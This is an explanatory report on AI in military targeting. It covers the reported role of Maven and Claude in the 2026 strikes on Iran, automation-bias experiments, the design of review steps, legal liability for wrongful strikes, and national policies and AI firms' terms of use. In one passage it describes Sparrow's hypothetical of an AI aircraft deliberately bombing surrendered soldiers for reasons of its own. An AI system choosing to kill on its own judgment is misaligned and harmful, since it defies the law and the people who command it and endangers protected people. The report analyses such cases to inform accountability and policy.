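The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited in The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). By 9 April they had hit more than 13,000, according to US Central Command figures quoted by Vision of Humanity. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the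 most important targets and help choose the weapons. According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, the scale and pace of the operations were new, but the use of AI was not, since several armies had been bringing it into their targeting for years.

There is less evidence about the role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which was then disputing its terms of use with the Pentagon. The Decoder relays newspaper reports that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. But Maven has many other components, and Defense One (2026) warned against treating Claude as the system itself. The Soufan Center (2026) noted that the details of Claude's use were not public, but thought it probably worked through a Palantir product that lets staff query operational data in ordinary language.

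A language model creates a different problem for a reviewer. An officer can compare a score with a photograph, but a well-written summary of 50 intelligence reports may leave out the one that casts doubt on the target, and the officer would have to open the reports to find it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people more likely to defer to a machine, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

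On the first day of the war, a missile struck a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly pupils. Klare cites a New York Times report that an ongoing US investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not establish that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, since an outdated map or a human mistake could also have led to the strike.

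A rate of 1,000 targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not show how long officers spent on each, because many teams can work in parallel and planners may have studied a fixed air-defence site for years. Only the Pentagon's records could show how long people spent reviewing targets the software had newly proposed.

### What a longer review would cost

In a hypothetical case, software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches a fifth of the errors still approves 80 wrong targets. Reviewing all 1,000 takes about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each, or 250 hours at 15 minutes each.

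The extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to examine new evidence. If 20 of the 100 wrong targets are women and the reviewer checks only the person's sex, listening to each voice for 15 minutes would reveal no more errors than listening for 20 seconds. The last row of the table assumes that the reviewer examines other evidence and catches 80 errors.

| Review of each target | Errors caught | Wrong targets approved | Total working time |
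|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 hours |
| 20 seconds, checking sex only | 20 | 80 | 5.6 hours |
| 15 minutes, checking sex only | 20 | 80 | 250 hours |
| 15 minutes, with new evidence | 80 | 20 | 250 hours |

On these assumptions, the longer review prevents 60 more wrong strikes and takes about four hours of work for each one prevented. Ten analysts working eight hours a day could finish it in just over three days. Even for a list of 37,000 people, 100 analysts working the same hours would need less than 12 days. A large army could spare that much staff time, though it would have to bomb more slowly.

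One of +972's sources defended the short review, arguing that nobody has time in war to investigate every target and that a junior militant does not justify the manpower. The militant could indeed take part in an attack during a longer review. But if he is too unimportant for an analyst to spend 15 minutes on, the military advantage of killing him is probably small, which makes it harder to justify killing his family with him.

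### Experiments on automation bias

The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches a fifth of the errors. Psychologists have tried to measure how often people follow wrong advice, and their results vary widely.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments using simulated drone missions, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian and then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot then gave a randomly generated assessment, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in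 the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online.

These participants had reasons to defer to the robot. The marking had disappeared, so they could not check it, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. In the second experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If that had been true, switching to its answer would have been sensible. But they mistakenly credited the robot with a skill it had never shown, even though it had told them it could be wrong.

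The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. Participants had seven or ten seconds, and parts of each aircraft were hidden. They then received advice, correct or incorrect at random, from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst. They changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people who knew the least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those who knew the most.

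That curve suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make people trust it too much. But it shows how often people switched answers, including to the correct one. Its upper end also depends on few people, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could verify the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8 per cent of cases and the civilians in 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they were told that the adviser had been tested extensively.

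This is encouraging evidence for training, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, little better than guessing between two answers. The cadets may have tried harder, and adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove that difference. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they failed to follow correct advice.

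People mostly resisted bad advice in the West Point study, where they could check it, and mostly gave in to it in Holbrook's, where they could not. Being able to check the advice may explain the difference, though the studies differed in other ways too. If it does, an officer who sees only a name and a score is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

### From volunteers to trained crews

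None of these studies tested officers who approve real strikes, and Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble military procedure. The volunteers had little training, and nobody died if they were wrong. The researchers also gave them wrong advice far more often than a useful system would, which might have made attentive volunteers suspicious.

Other differences could make real crews more vulnerable. Users have less reason to check a system that has been right for weeks, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people follow wrong advice more often when the automation has been consistently accurate. Crews also get tired, and their commanders may press them for results. One of +972's sources recalled superiors shouting for more targets.

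Medical studies offer some evidence of how trained professionals respond when AI suggestions are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, found that accuracy fell much less when the AI was wrong, by about 5 percentage points overall and 10 among students. Experience therefore seems to reduce the problem but not remove it, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

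Human advisers can also have this influence. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths at the expense of civilians, 49 per cent of those with a robot and 48 per cent of those with a human changed their answer. Most changed it again when they received the opposite advice. No group answered a second time without advice, so repeating the question may have caused some of the changes. Still, the result suggests that replacing the software with a confident colleague would not make a commander's judgement independent.

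Disregarding a machine's output can also kill people. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, although the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded correct information about the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people wrongly trusting their own judgement over the system's output.

These experiments show that wrong advice can change a person's decision about whether to kill, but they cannot show how often this would happen in an army. They also address only one cause of bad approvals. If officers accept a list because they were ordered to, as +972's sources described, the orders are at fault. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction, which means training individual reviewers would not be enough.

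### Designing the approval step

Evidence that the software did not use helps a reviewer most. Suppose a first check catches 60 of 100 wrong targets and a second, independent check catches 60 per cent of the remaining 40, leaving 16. If both checks rely on the same phone record, the second may miss the same errors and leave nearly all 40. For a suspected militant, independent evidence might be an informant who knows the man by sight, or recent video of the person now carrying the phone. The IDF's rules already forbid analysts to rely solely on a suggestion from Habsora. +972's sources say the army did not require such checks for junior militants.

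The order in which a reviewer sees information may also matter. An analyst who reads the evidence and records a view before seeing the software's score has their own opinion to compare with it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which designs that made people think before accepting AI advice reduced overtrust. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so armies should expect reviewers to complain and should not judge an interface by how much its users like it.

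Minimum review times are easy to enforce, since the software can disable the approval button for 15 minutes. Their weakness, as the sum above shows, is that the reviewer may spend the delay reading something else. They also suit a planned attack, such as bombing a house, better than defence against incoming missiles, because an army can usually wait before a planned attack and a crew under missile attack cannot.

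Requiring a written reason gives the reviewer a task to do in the time available. The reason should name the evidence that makes the target lawful, and "high score" should not count. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. The study supports written reasons only indirectly, because it tested accountability. Officers under pressure could paste the same sentence into every file, but investigators would be able to see the repetition. A record of what each analyst examined could also settle much of the dispute about the 20 seconds.

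Warnings require fewer resources, but they appear to work less well when they matter most. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 study, participants classified patterns of light and dark cells with help from a system that was wrong about one type of pattern. On those patterns, participants who had been warned made errors 32 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those who had not been warned and 4 per cent for those who worked without the system. The warning helped more in a later phase, when it reduced errors from 24 to 15 per cent. An army that relied on a warning label would therefore gain little while its staff were reviewing targets.

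Planted errors test whether reviewers are paying attention. The software adds false targets to the list, records who approves them, and removes them before anyone can strike. Airports use a similar method, inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching simulated luggage missed 30 per cent of target objects when one image in 100 contained a target, but only 7 per cent when half did.

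The test has to be large and realistic. If a unit catches 4 of 20 planted errors, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent. With 40 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 15 to 26 per cent. The planted errors should also resemble the software's real mistakes, such as flagging a civilian who has inherited a militant's phone, because catching absurd errors does not show that a unit would catch plausible ones. A planted target could reach a pilot, so the system that releases strike orders needs its own means of blocking planted targets.

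Rejection rates are easy to track because the software already records every decision, but they are of little use alone. A reviewer who rejected 10 per cent of the 1,000 targets at random would seem strict but catch only about 10 of the 100 errors and discard about 90 correct targets. The rate becomes useful when the army also thoroughly audits a random sample of proposals. If the audit finds that 10 per cent of proposals are wrong and reviewers reject only 2 per cent, they must be approving at least 80 wrong targets in every 1,000.

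An army could require commanders to suspend approvals whenever reviewers reject a much smaller share of targets than the latest audit found to be wrong, and to order a new audit each time they lower the threshold. If +972's sources are right, the Israeli army already had the audit figure, an error rate of 10 per cent, when it told officers that they no longer needed to examine the evidence.

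## Who answers for a wrongful strike

Suppose a colonel orders a search for military lorries along ten kilometres of road, and a lieutenant launches a loitering munition to carry it out. Seventy minutes later, after jamming has cut the radio link, the software matches a bus to its profile of a lorry. The munition dives and kills thirty civilian passengers. A week earlier, the manufacturer had sent an update that made the software more likely to confuse buses with lorries, and nobody had tested it.

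States agree that responsibility for the strike cannot pass to the machine. The families could try to hold the state, the lieutenant, the colonel or the manufacturer responsible, and the law applies a different test to each.

### The state's duty to make reparation

The law of state responsibility is mostly customary, and the UN's International Law Commission set it out in articles in 2001. A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. It must then make full reparation, which after a fatal strike mainly means compensation.

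A weapon's autonomy hardly affects whether a strike is attributed to the state. The lieutenant belongs to the armed forces, so when she launches the munition, the state is acting, even if she disobeyed orders. The CCW's experts confirmed in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) that states are responsible for every internationally wrongful act involving these weapons.

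Proving a breach is harder, because IHL does not prohibit every attack that kills civilians. The army probably failed to take feasible precautions when it sent untested software to search a road that buses use. But if it had tested the update, found very few errors and chosen a road that civilians had abandoned months before, the same thirty deaths might involve no breach, and the state would then owe the families nothing. The families do not have to prove that anyone meant to kill civilians, but they do need the test results and the mission order, which the army holds.

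Victims and their families would struggle to find a court. State immunity usually prevents people from suing a foreign government over what its forces did in war, and the International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm done in a war that ended in 2003. More often, governments pay without accepting liability. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed when its warship Vincennes shot down their airliner.

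States could remove the need to prove a breach, as they did for satellites. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if no one was careless. The Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars in 1981 after one of its nuclear-powered satellites scattered debris over Canadian territory. Under a similar rule, the families would need to show only whose munition hit the bus. They would then be better off than the victims of a stray artillery shell, but a government could fairly accept that as a condition of letting a weapon select targets.

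### The lieutenant's criminal liability

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge unless the statute provides otherwise. For a consequence such as the passengers' deaths, the accused must mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014 the court's appeals judges interpreted the quoted words as requiring virtual certainty.

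The lieutenant meant to destroy lorries and did not know about the bus, so she is not guilty. She might also escape conviction if a test report had warned her that the mission carried a 78 per cent chance of striking a civilian vehicle, because she would have known that such a strike was likely, but not that it was virtually certain.

A gunner who shells a bus after honestly mistaking it for a lorry is not guilty of this crime either, but prosecutors can ask what he saw and whether his mistake was honest. In the lieutenant's case, nobody looked at the bus and formed a belief about it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) treats Article 30 as a deeper obstacle than the difficulty of explaining the software's output, and the example supports that view.

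Other courts have accepted less than certainty. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. By that standard, an officer who launched despite knowing of the 78 per cent risk could be guilty, but one who had never seen the report would not be.

In 2007 the same tribunal convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, over rocket attacks on Zagreb. The judges treated the attacks as directed at civilians because the rockets were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city. A court could draw a similar inference about someone who sent a munition known to be erratic into a crowded town. That inference would be difficult to draw if the munition were sent to a country road where the army had reason to expect military lorries.

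National military law can also punish carelessness, for example as dereliction of duty, though armies often discipline those responsible instead of prosecuting them. In 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but charged none, saying that the attack was unintentional and therefore not a war crime. People had chosen that target, which shows that serious failures can kill civilians without anyone being convicted even when no autonomous weapon is involved.

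### The colonel's liability for subordinates

The colonel could be guilty of a crime through his own order, but only if he had the intent and knowledge that Article 30 requires. Article 28 offers prosecutors another route. It makes a military commander responsible when:

- forces under his effective command and control commit a crime because he failed to control them properly
- he knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so
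- he did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or refer it for prosecution

"Should have known" is a much lower standard than virtual certainty, and a colonel who ignored an untested update might well meet it. But the article also requires that his forces committed a crime. Since a munition cannot commit a crime and the lieutenant did not commit one, the colonel's carelessness alone is not enough. A court could not simply count the munition as one of his "forces", because Article 22 of the statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

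The lack of an underlying crime is a greater obstacle than effective control. Justice in Conflict considers effective control the main problem, and nearly impossible to prove once a weapon operates without human input, but a colonel controls a lieutenant whether or not anyone controls the munition.

If the commander learned that the new software had hit a bus and then ordered the same mission again, he could no longer say he was unaware of the danger. After four or five such strikes, a court might find that he knew what would happen. An army that properly investigates the first incident therefore makes later ones easier to prosecute.

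### The manufacturer's civil liability

If the families sued the manufacturer, they would normally allege negligence or a defective product. To prove negligence, they would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) explains that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. The company might argue that nobody could have predicted this particular error, but a company that makes target-recognition software can foresee that it will sometimes pick the wrong vehicle.

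Product liability does not require proof of carelessness. The European Union's new directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats a product as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after sale. An update that made the software worse at recognising buses would be good evidence of a defect.

These rules developed mainly for civilian goods, and military suppliers have additional defences. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected contractors that build equipment to reasonably precise, government-approved specifications, provided they warn the government of dangers it doesn't know about. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), families of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed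 the case, holding that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom force is directed in combat, even by mistake. The bus passengers' families would probably fail in a US court for the same reason.

Prosecuting the company's staff is also difficult. Hassan and Osman argue in *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility* that Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute already covers people who provide the means for a crime. But the article requires them to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. It would cover an engineer who supplied a weapon for a massacre, but not one who released a bad update while trying to sell an accurate weapon.

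### The responsibility gap

Thirty people could therefore die without anyone being guilty. Matthias described the underlying problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), before armies had weapons of this kind. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that if a machine learns, they cannot in principle predict its behaviour, so it is unfair to blame them. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will leave a gap.

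The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagined an aircraft controlled by sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no error in identifying them, and it acts for reasons of its own, such as to avoid the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow considered three possible culprits:

- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people. If it learns from experience, they also cannot control what it will later choose.
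- **The commander** ordered the mission, but the order did not determine the machine's choice.
- **The machine** cannot be punished unless it can suffer in a way that people take seriously, and Sparrow doubted that it ever could.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to take the blame. He argued that a war can be just only if someone can answer for each death, because killing people when no one can be held responsible treats them like vermin. He concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

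The most common reply is that somebody always chose to activate the weapon and accepted the risk, as an artillery officer does. Sparrow anticipated this reply and accepted that the comparison "may be close enough" if autonomy only means that the weapon's behaviour is hard to predict. But he thought it unfair to blame the commander if the machine really chooses.

By Sparrow's own reasoning, the colonel can be held responsible for the strike on the bus, because the munition only compared sensor readings with a profile. The gap in this case comes from Article 30. Sparrow's argument would be harder to dismiss if an army gave an AI agent a broad goal and let it choose the targets and the means. Even then, people would have decided to arm the agent, and its unpredictability would be a reason to blame them.

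States can narrow the legal gap by making it a crime to launch an autonomous weapon recklessly. Under the Rome Statute's amendment rules, a new war crime would not need ratification by seven-eighths of members, as a change to Article 30 would, but it would bind only the members that accept it. It would cover the officer who ignored the 78 per cent warning. Extending criminal liability to negligence would cover the colonel who never asked for a test, but it might also send people to prison for honest errors made under fire, so disciplinary penalties suit negligence better.

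Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This "blank check" would partly answer Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, since a general who signed it would have agreed to take the blame. That agreement could justify dismissing the general, but not convicting them of a war crime, because it does not show that they intended the crime.

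Criminal law may not provide a complete answer. In a 2019 literature review, the international lawyer Carrie McDougall found that experts disagreed about the accountability gap largely because they started from different assumptions, and that international criminal law would not settle the debate. A state can owe compensation for a weapon that nobody controlled, and its failure to control the weapon may be the breach. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

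### The moral crumple zone

After a public outcry, the army might be tempted to blame the lieutenant, who pressed the button. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this danger after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed or managed it.

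One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but plant managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

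The operators did make the accident worse, so the concept does not excuse everyone at the controls. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and Uber kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge the company.

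Investigators could judge the lieutenant fairly by asking whether a competent colleague with the same screen, training and time would have prevented the strike. Nobody in her position could have prevented it with the link down and no warning about the update. If the link had worked and she had ignored clear video of a bus for thirty seconds, she would deserve much of the blame.

Bo (2025) argues in *Countering the humans vs AWS narrative and the inevitable accountability gaps* that wrong strikes usually result from linked errors by people and machines, so accountability should cover the whole system. In the bus case, investigators would then look at the officer who accepted the update and the commander who set no rule on testing. Spreading blame this widely could leave nobody accountable, but an army can prevent that by naming the person responsible for each step beforehand.

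### What investigators need

The munition destroys itself, but most of the evidence need not be on board.

| Record | What it would show | Can it survive the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Software version, test results and legal review | Whether the army knew how often this version confused buses with lorries | Yes |
| Target profile and the confidence needed for a strike | Whether the software malfunctioned or worked as designed | Yes |
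| Limits on area, time and number of strikes, with the names of those who approved them | Who accepted the risk, and on what information | Yes |
| The operator's screen and commands, and the state of the link | Whether the lieutenant could have stopped the strike | Yes, if the control station records them |
| The munition's last images and match scores | What the software registered before it struck | Only if the munition sends them in time or part of its memory survives |

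An army that kept the first three records could identify the untested update without recovering any wreckage. Jamming and explosions therefore excuse only some gaps in the evidence.

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for and prosecute people suspected of the gravest violations, and Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report breaches. Neither specifies what a weapon must record or how long an army must keep the data. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk civilian systems to be kept for at least six months, but it does not cover military systems.

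Under the Geneva draft of December 2025, states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may violate IHL. In the September debate, Ukraine said that this duty is already customary law and not purely a domestic matter (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, transcript). Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", which could have made room for outside investigators. According to the chair, the adopted text includes measures on responsibility and accountability.

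But it no longer requires traceability. The United Kingdom told the same meeting that the term generally means being able to reconstruct an AI system's data and the logic behind its outputs, not tracing a strike to a responsible person. It was willing to rely on "explainability" instead, but the final text no longer includes that word either. Investigators would need both kinds of tracing to establish why the software chose the bus and who allowed it to.

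### Courts and inquiries so far

By late 2026, no widely reported judgment had dealt with a strike in which an autonomous weapon selected the wrong target. *Koohi* is one of the closest precedents, but it concerned a system whose crew decided to fire.

The most relevant recent inquiry is the Pentagon's unpublished investigation of the American strike on the school in Minab, Iran. Software helped prepare the target list, but people approved the strikes. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which relies on officials' descriptions of the investigation, reports that it attributed the strike to an accumulation of smaller failures.

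The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. Some staff expected Palantir's Maven system to catch outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding its defects, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News's *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that no member of the teams that work to reduce civilian harm had reviewed the site.

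On this account, the analyst had relevant information but did not choose the targets, and the people who chose them apparently did not have that information. That would make intent very hard to prove against any individual, even though the weapon was not autonomous. The United States could still be found responsible, because the information was in its own files.

In September 2026, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the finding is not binding. The White House dismissed it and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

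Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. The court could take the case only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred it, and the United States could veto a referral. American courts and courts-martial could try those involved, but by September the Pentagon had not published its report, which officials said had been nearly complete for several months.

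## National policies and AI companies' terms of use

While the Geneva talks continue, armies follow their own governments' rules. The most detailed published set is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive sets out how officials decide whether the armed forces may build and use autonomous weapons. It does not ban these weapons or require a person in the loop, though many people believe it does. Before the revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy.

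### What the directive requires

The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons be designed so that the people who command and operate them can use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not explain which level is appropriate, as Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic complained. A commander's decision to launch can be enough. The vague wording allows one rule to cover both a ship's gun and a drone that searches for tanks, but it also makes a breach hard to prove.

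Other requirements are more specific. When the Department of Defense released the revision, it said that a weapon must have performed reliably under realistic conditions, and that the people who authorise or operate it must follow the law of war and safety rules. The weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask the operator for further input. These limits on time and area resemble those the ICRC wants, but commanders choose them and no rule sets a maximum.

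Most weapons that select their own targets also need approval from three senior officials, once before development and again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

| Weapon | Does it need senior review? |
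|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a tank its operator chose | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles while the crew supervise | No, because supervised defences against objects are exempt |
| Jammer that selects enemy radars by itself | No, because it uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| Loitering munition that searches for tanks | Yes |
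| Sentry gun that selects people, even under supervision | Yes |
| Mine or cyber weapon | The directive does not apply |

The exclusion of mines and cyber weapons dates from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The directive also does not cover software that only proposes targets, because it is not a weapon.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", though not the legal review. An army at war could often claim such a need. It is also unclear how many weapons have gone through the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or officials had granted waivers.

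### Changes since 2025

The directive did not change in 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11, which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The update was still pending in late July, and public reporting does not show whether the department met the September deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the new text sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited human judgement (Gallego, 2026).

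Definitions could matter as much as procedures. Just Security noted in July that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because crews must use them semi-autonomously under doctrine and policy. The department could make these weapons autonomous by changing a document, without any new engineering.

Other documents suggest that the department is moving toward greater autonomy. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the new text envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for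 critical operational decisions. That may describe current practice, but the directive does not require it. In the autumn Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials had deadlines for working out the details.

Congress has mostly required reports. Its defence act for 2024 requires the department to report changes to the directive within 30 days, and the act for 2025 requires annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither act limits what the weapons may do. In 2026 a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), but the panel's vote did not make them law.

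### China, Russia, the United Kingdom and Israel

China's policy sounds stricter than the American one, because it calls for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Its 2022 working paper gives such a weapon five features:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
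- It learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, the fourth alone means the ban covers almost no weapons, since one that attacked regardless of the target would endanger the army's own troops. China calls other autonomous weapons acceptable if people can suspend them at any time. Taken literally, that condition would exclude a drone whose radio link is jammed. Many weapons therefore fall between China's two categories, and it is unclear from the paper whether armies may use them.

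The United Kingdom has also relied on a narrow definition. For years its military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no weapon could then do. Since 2022 the government has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, and that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged it to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, but it declined. Without one, Parliament cannot easily check whether the government is following its own policy.

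Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. In 2022 it adopted a defence ministry policy document on weapons with AI. Israel has not published an equivalent of the American directive. It says in Geneva that people exercise judgement throughout a weapon's development and use. This position is compatible with weapons such as the Israeli-made Harpy, a loitering munition that finds and attacks radars by itself.

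### Voluntary declarations

The United States launched its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed it, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan, but not China or Russia. The declaration calls for legal reviews, testing, training, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Its first version called for personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The version that other countries endorsed from November 2023 calls only for "appropriate care", so governments could sign it without promising any particular human role.

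The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, whose final texts are also non-binding.

| Summit | Text | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 countries, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 countries, including the United States but not China |
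| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 countries present, without the United States or China |

The hosts did not invite Russia to the summit in The Hague, and Israel attended but did not sign. Support fell as the texts became more specific, but a change of government in Washington also contributed. The United Kingdom, France, Germany and Ukraine signed in A Coruña, so the commitments still cover several armies that are buying or using these weapons.

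### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

Because there are few binding rules, a supplier's contract can become the most specific limit on how an army uses AI. The clearest example is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute, largely from undisputed facts.

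US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted work such as offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

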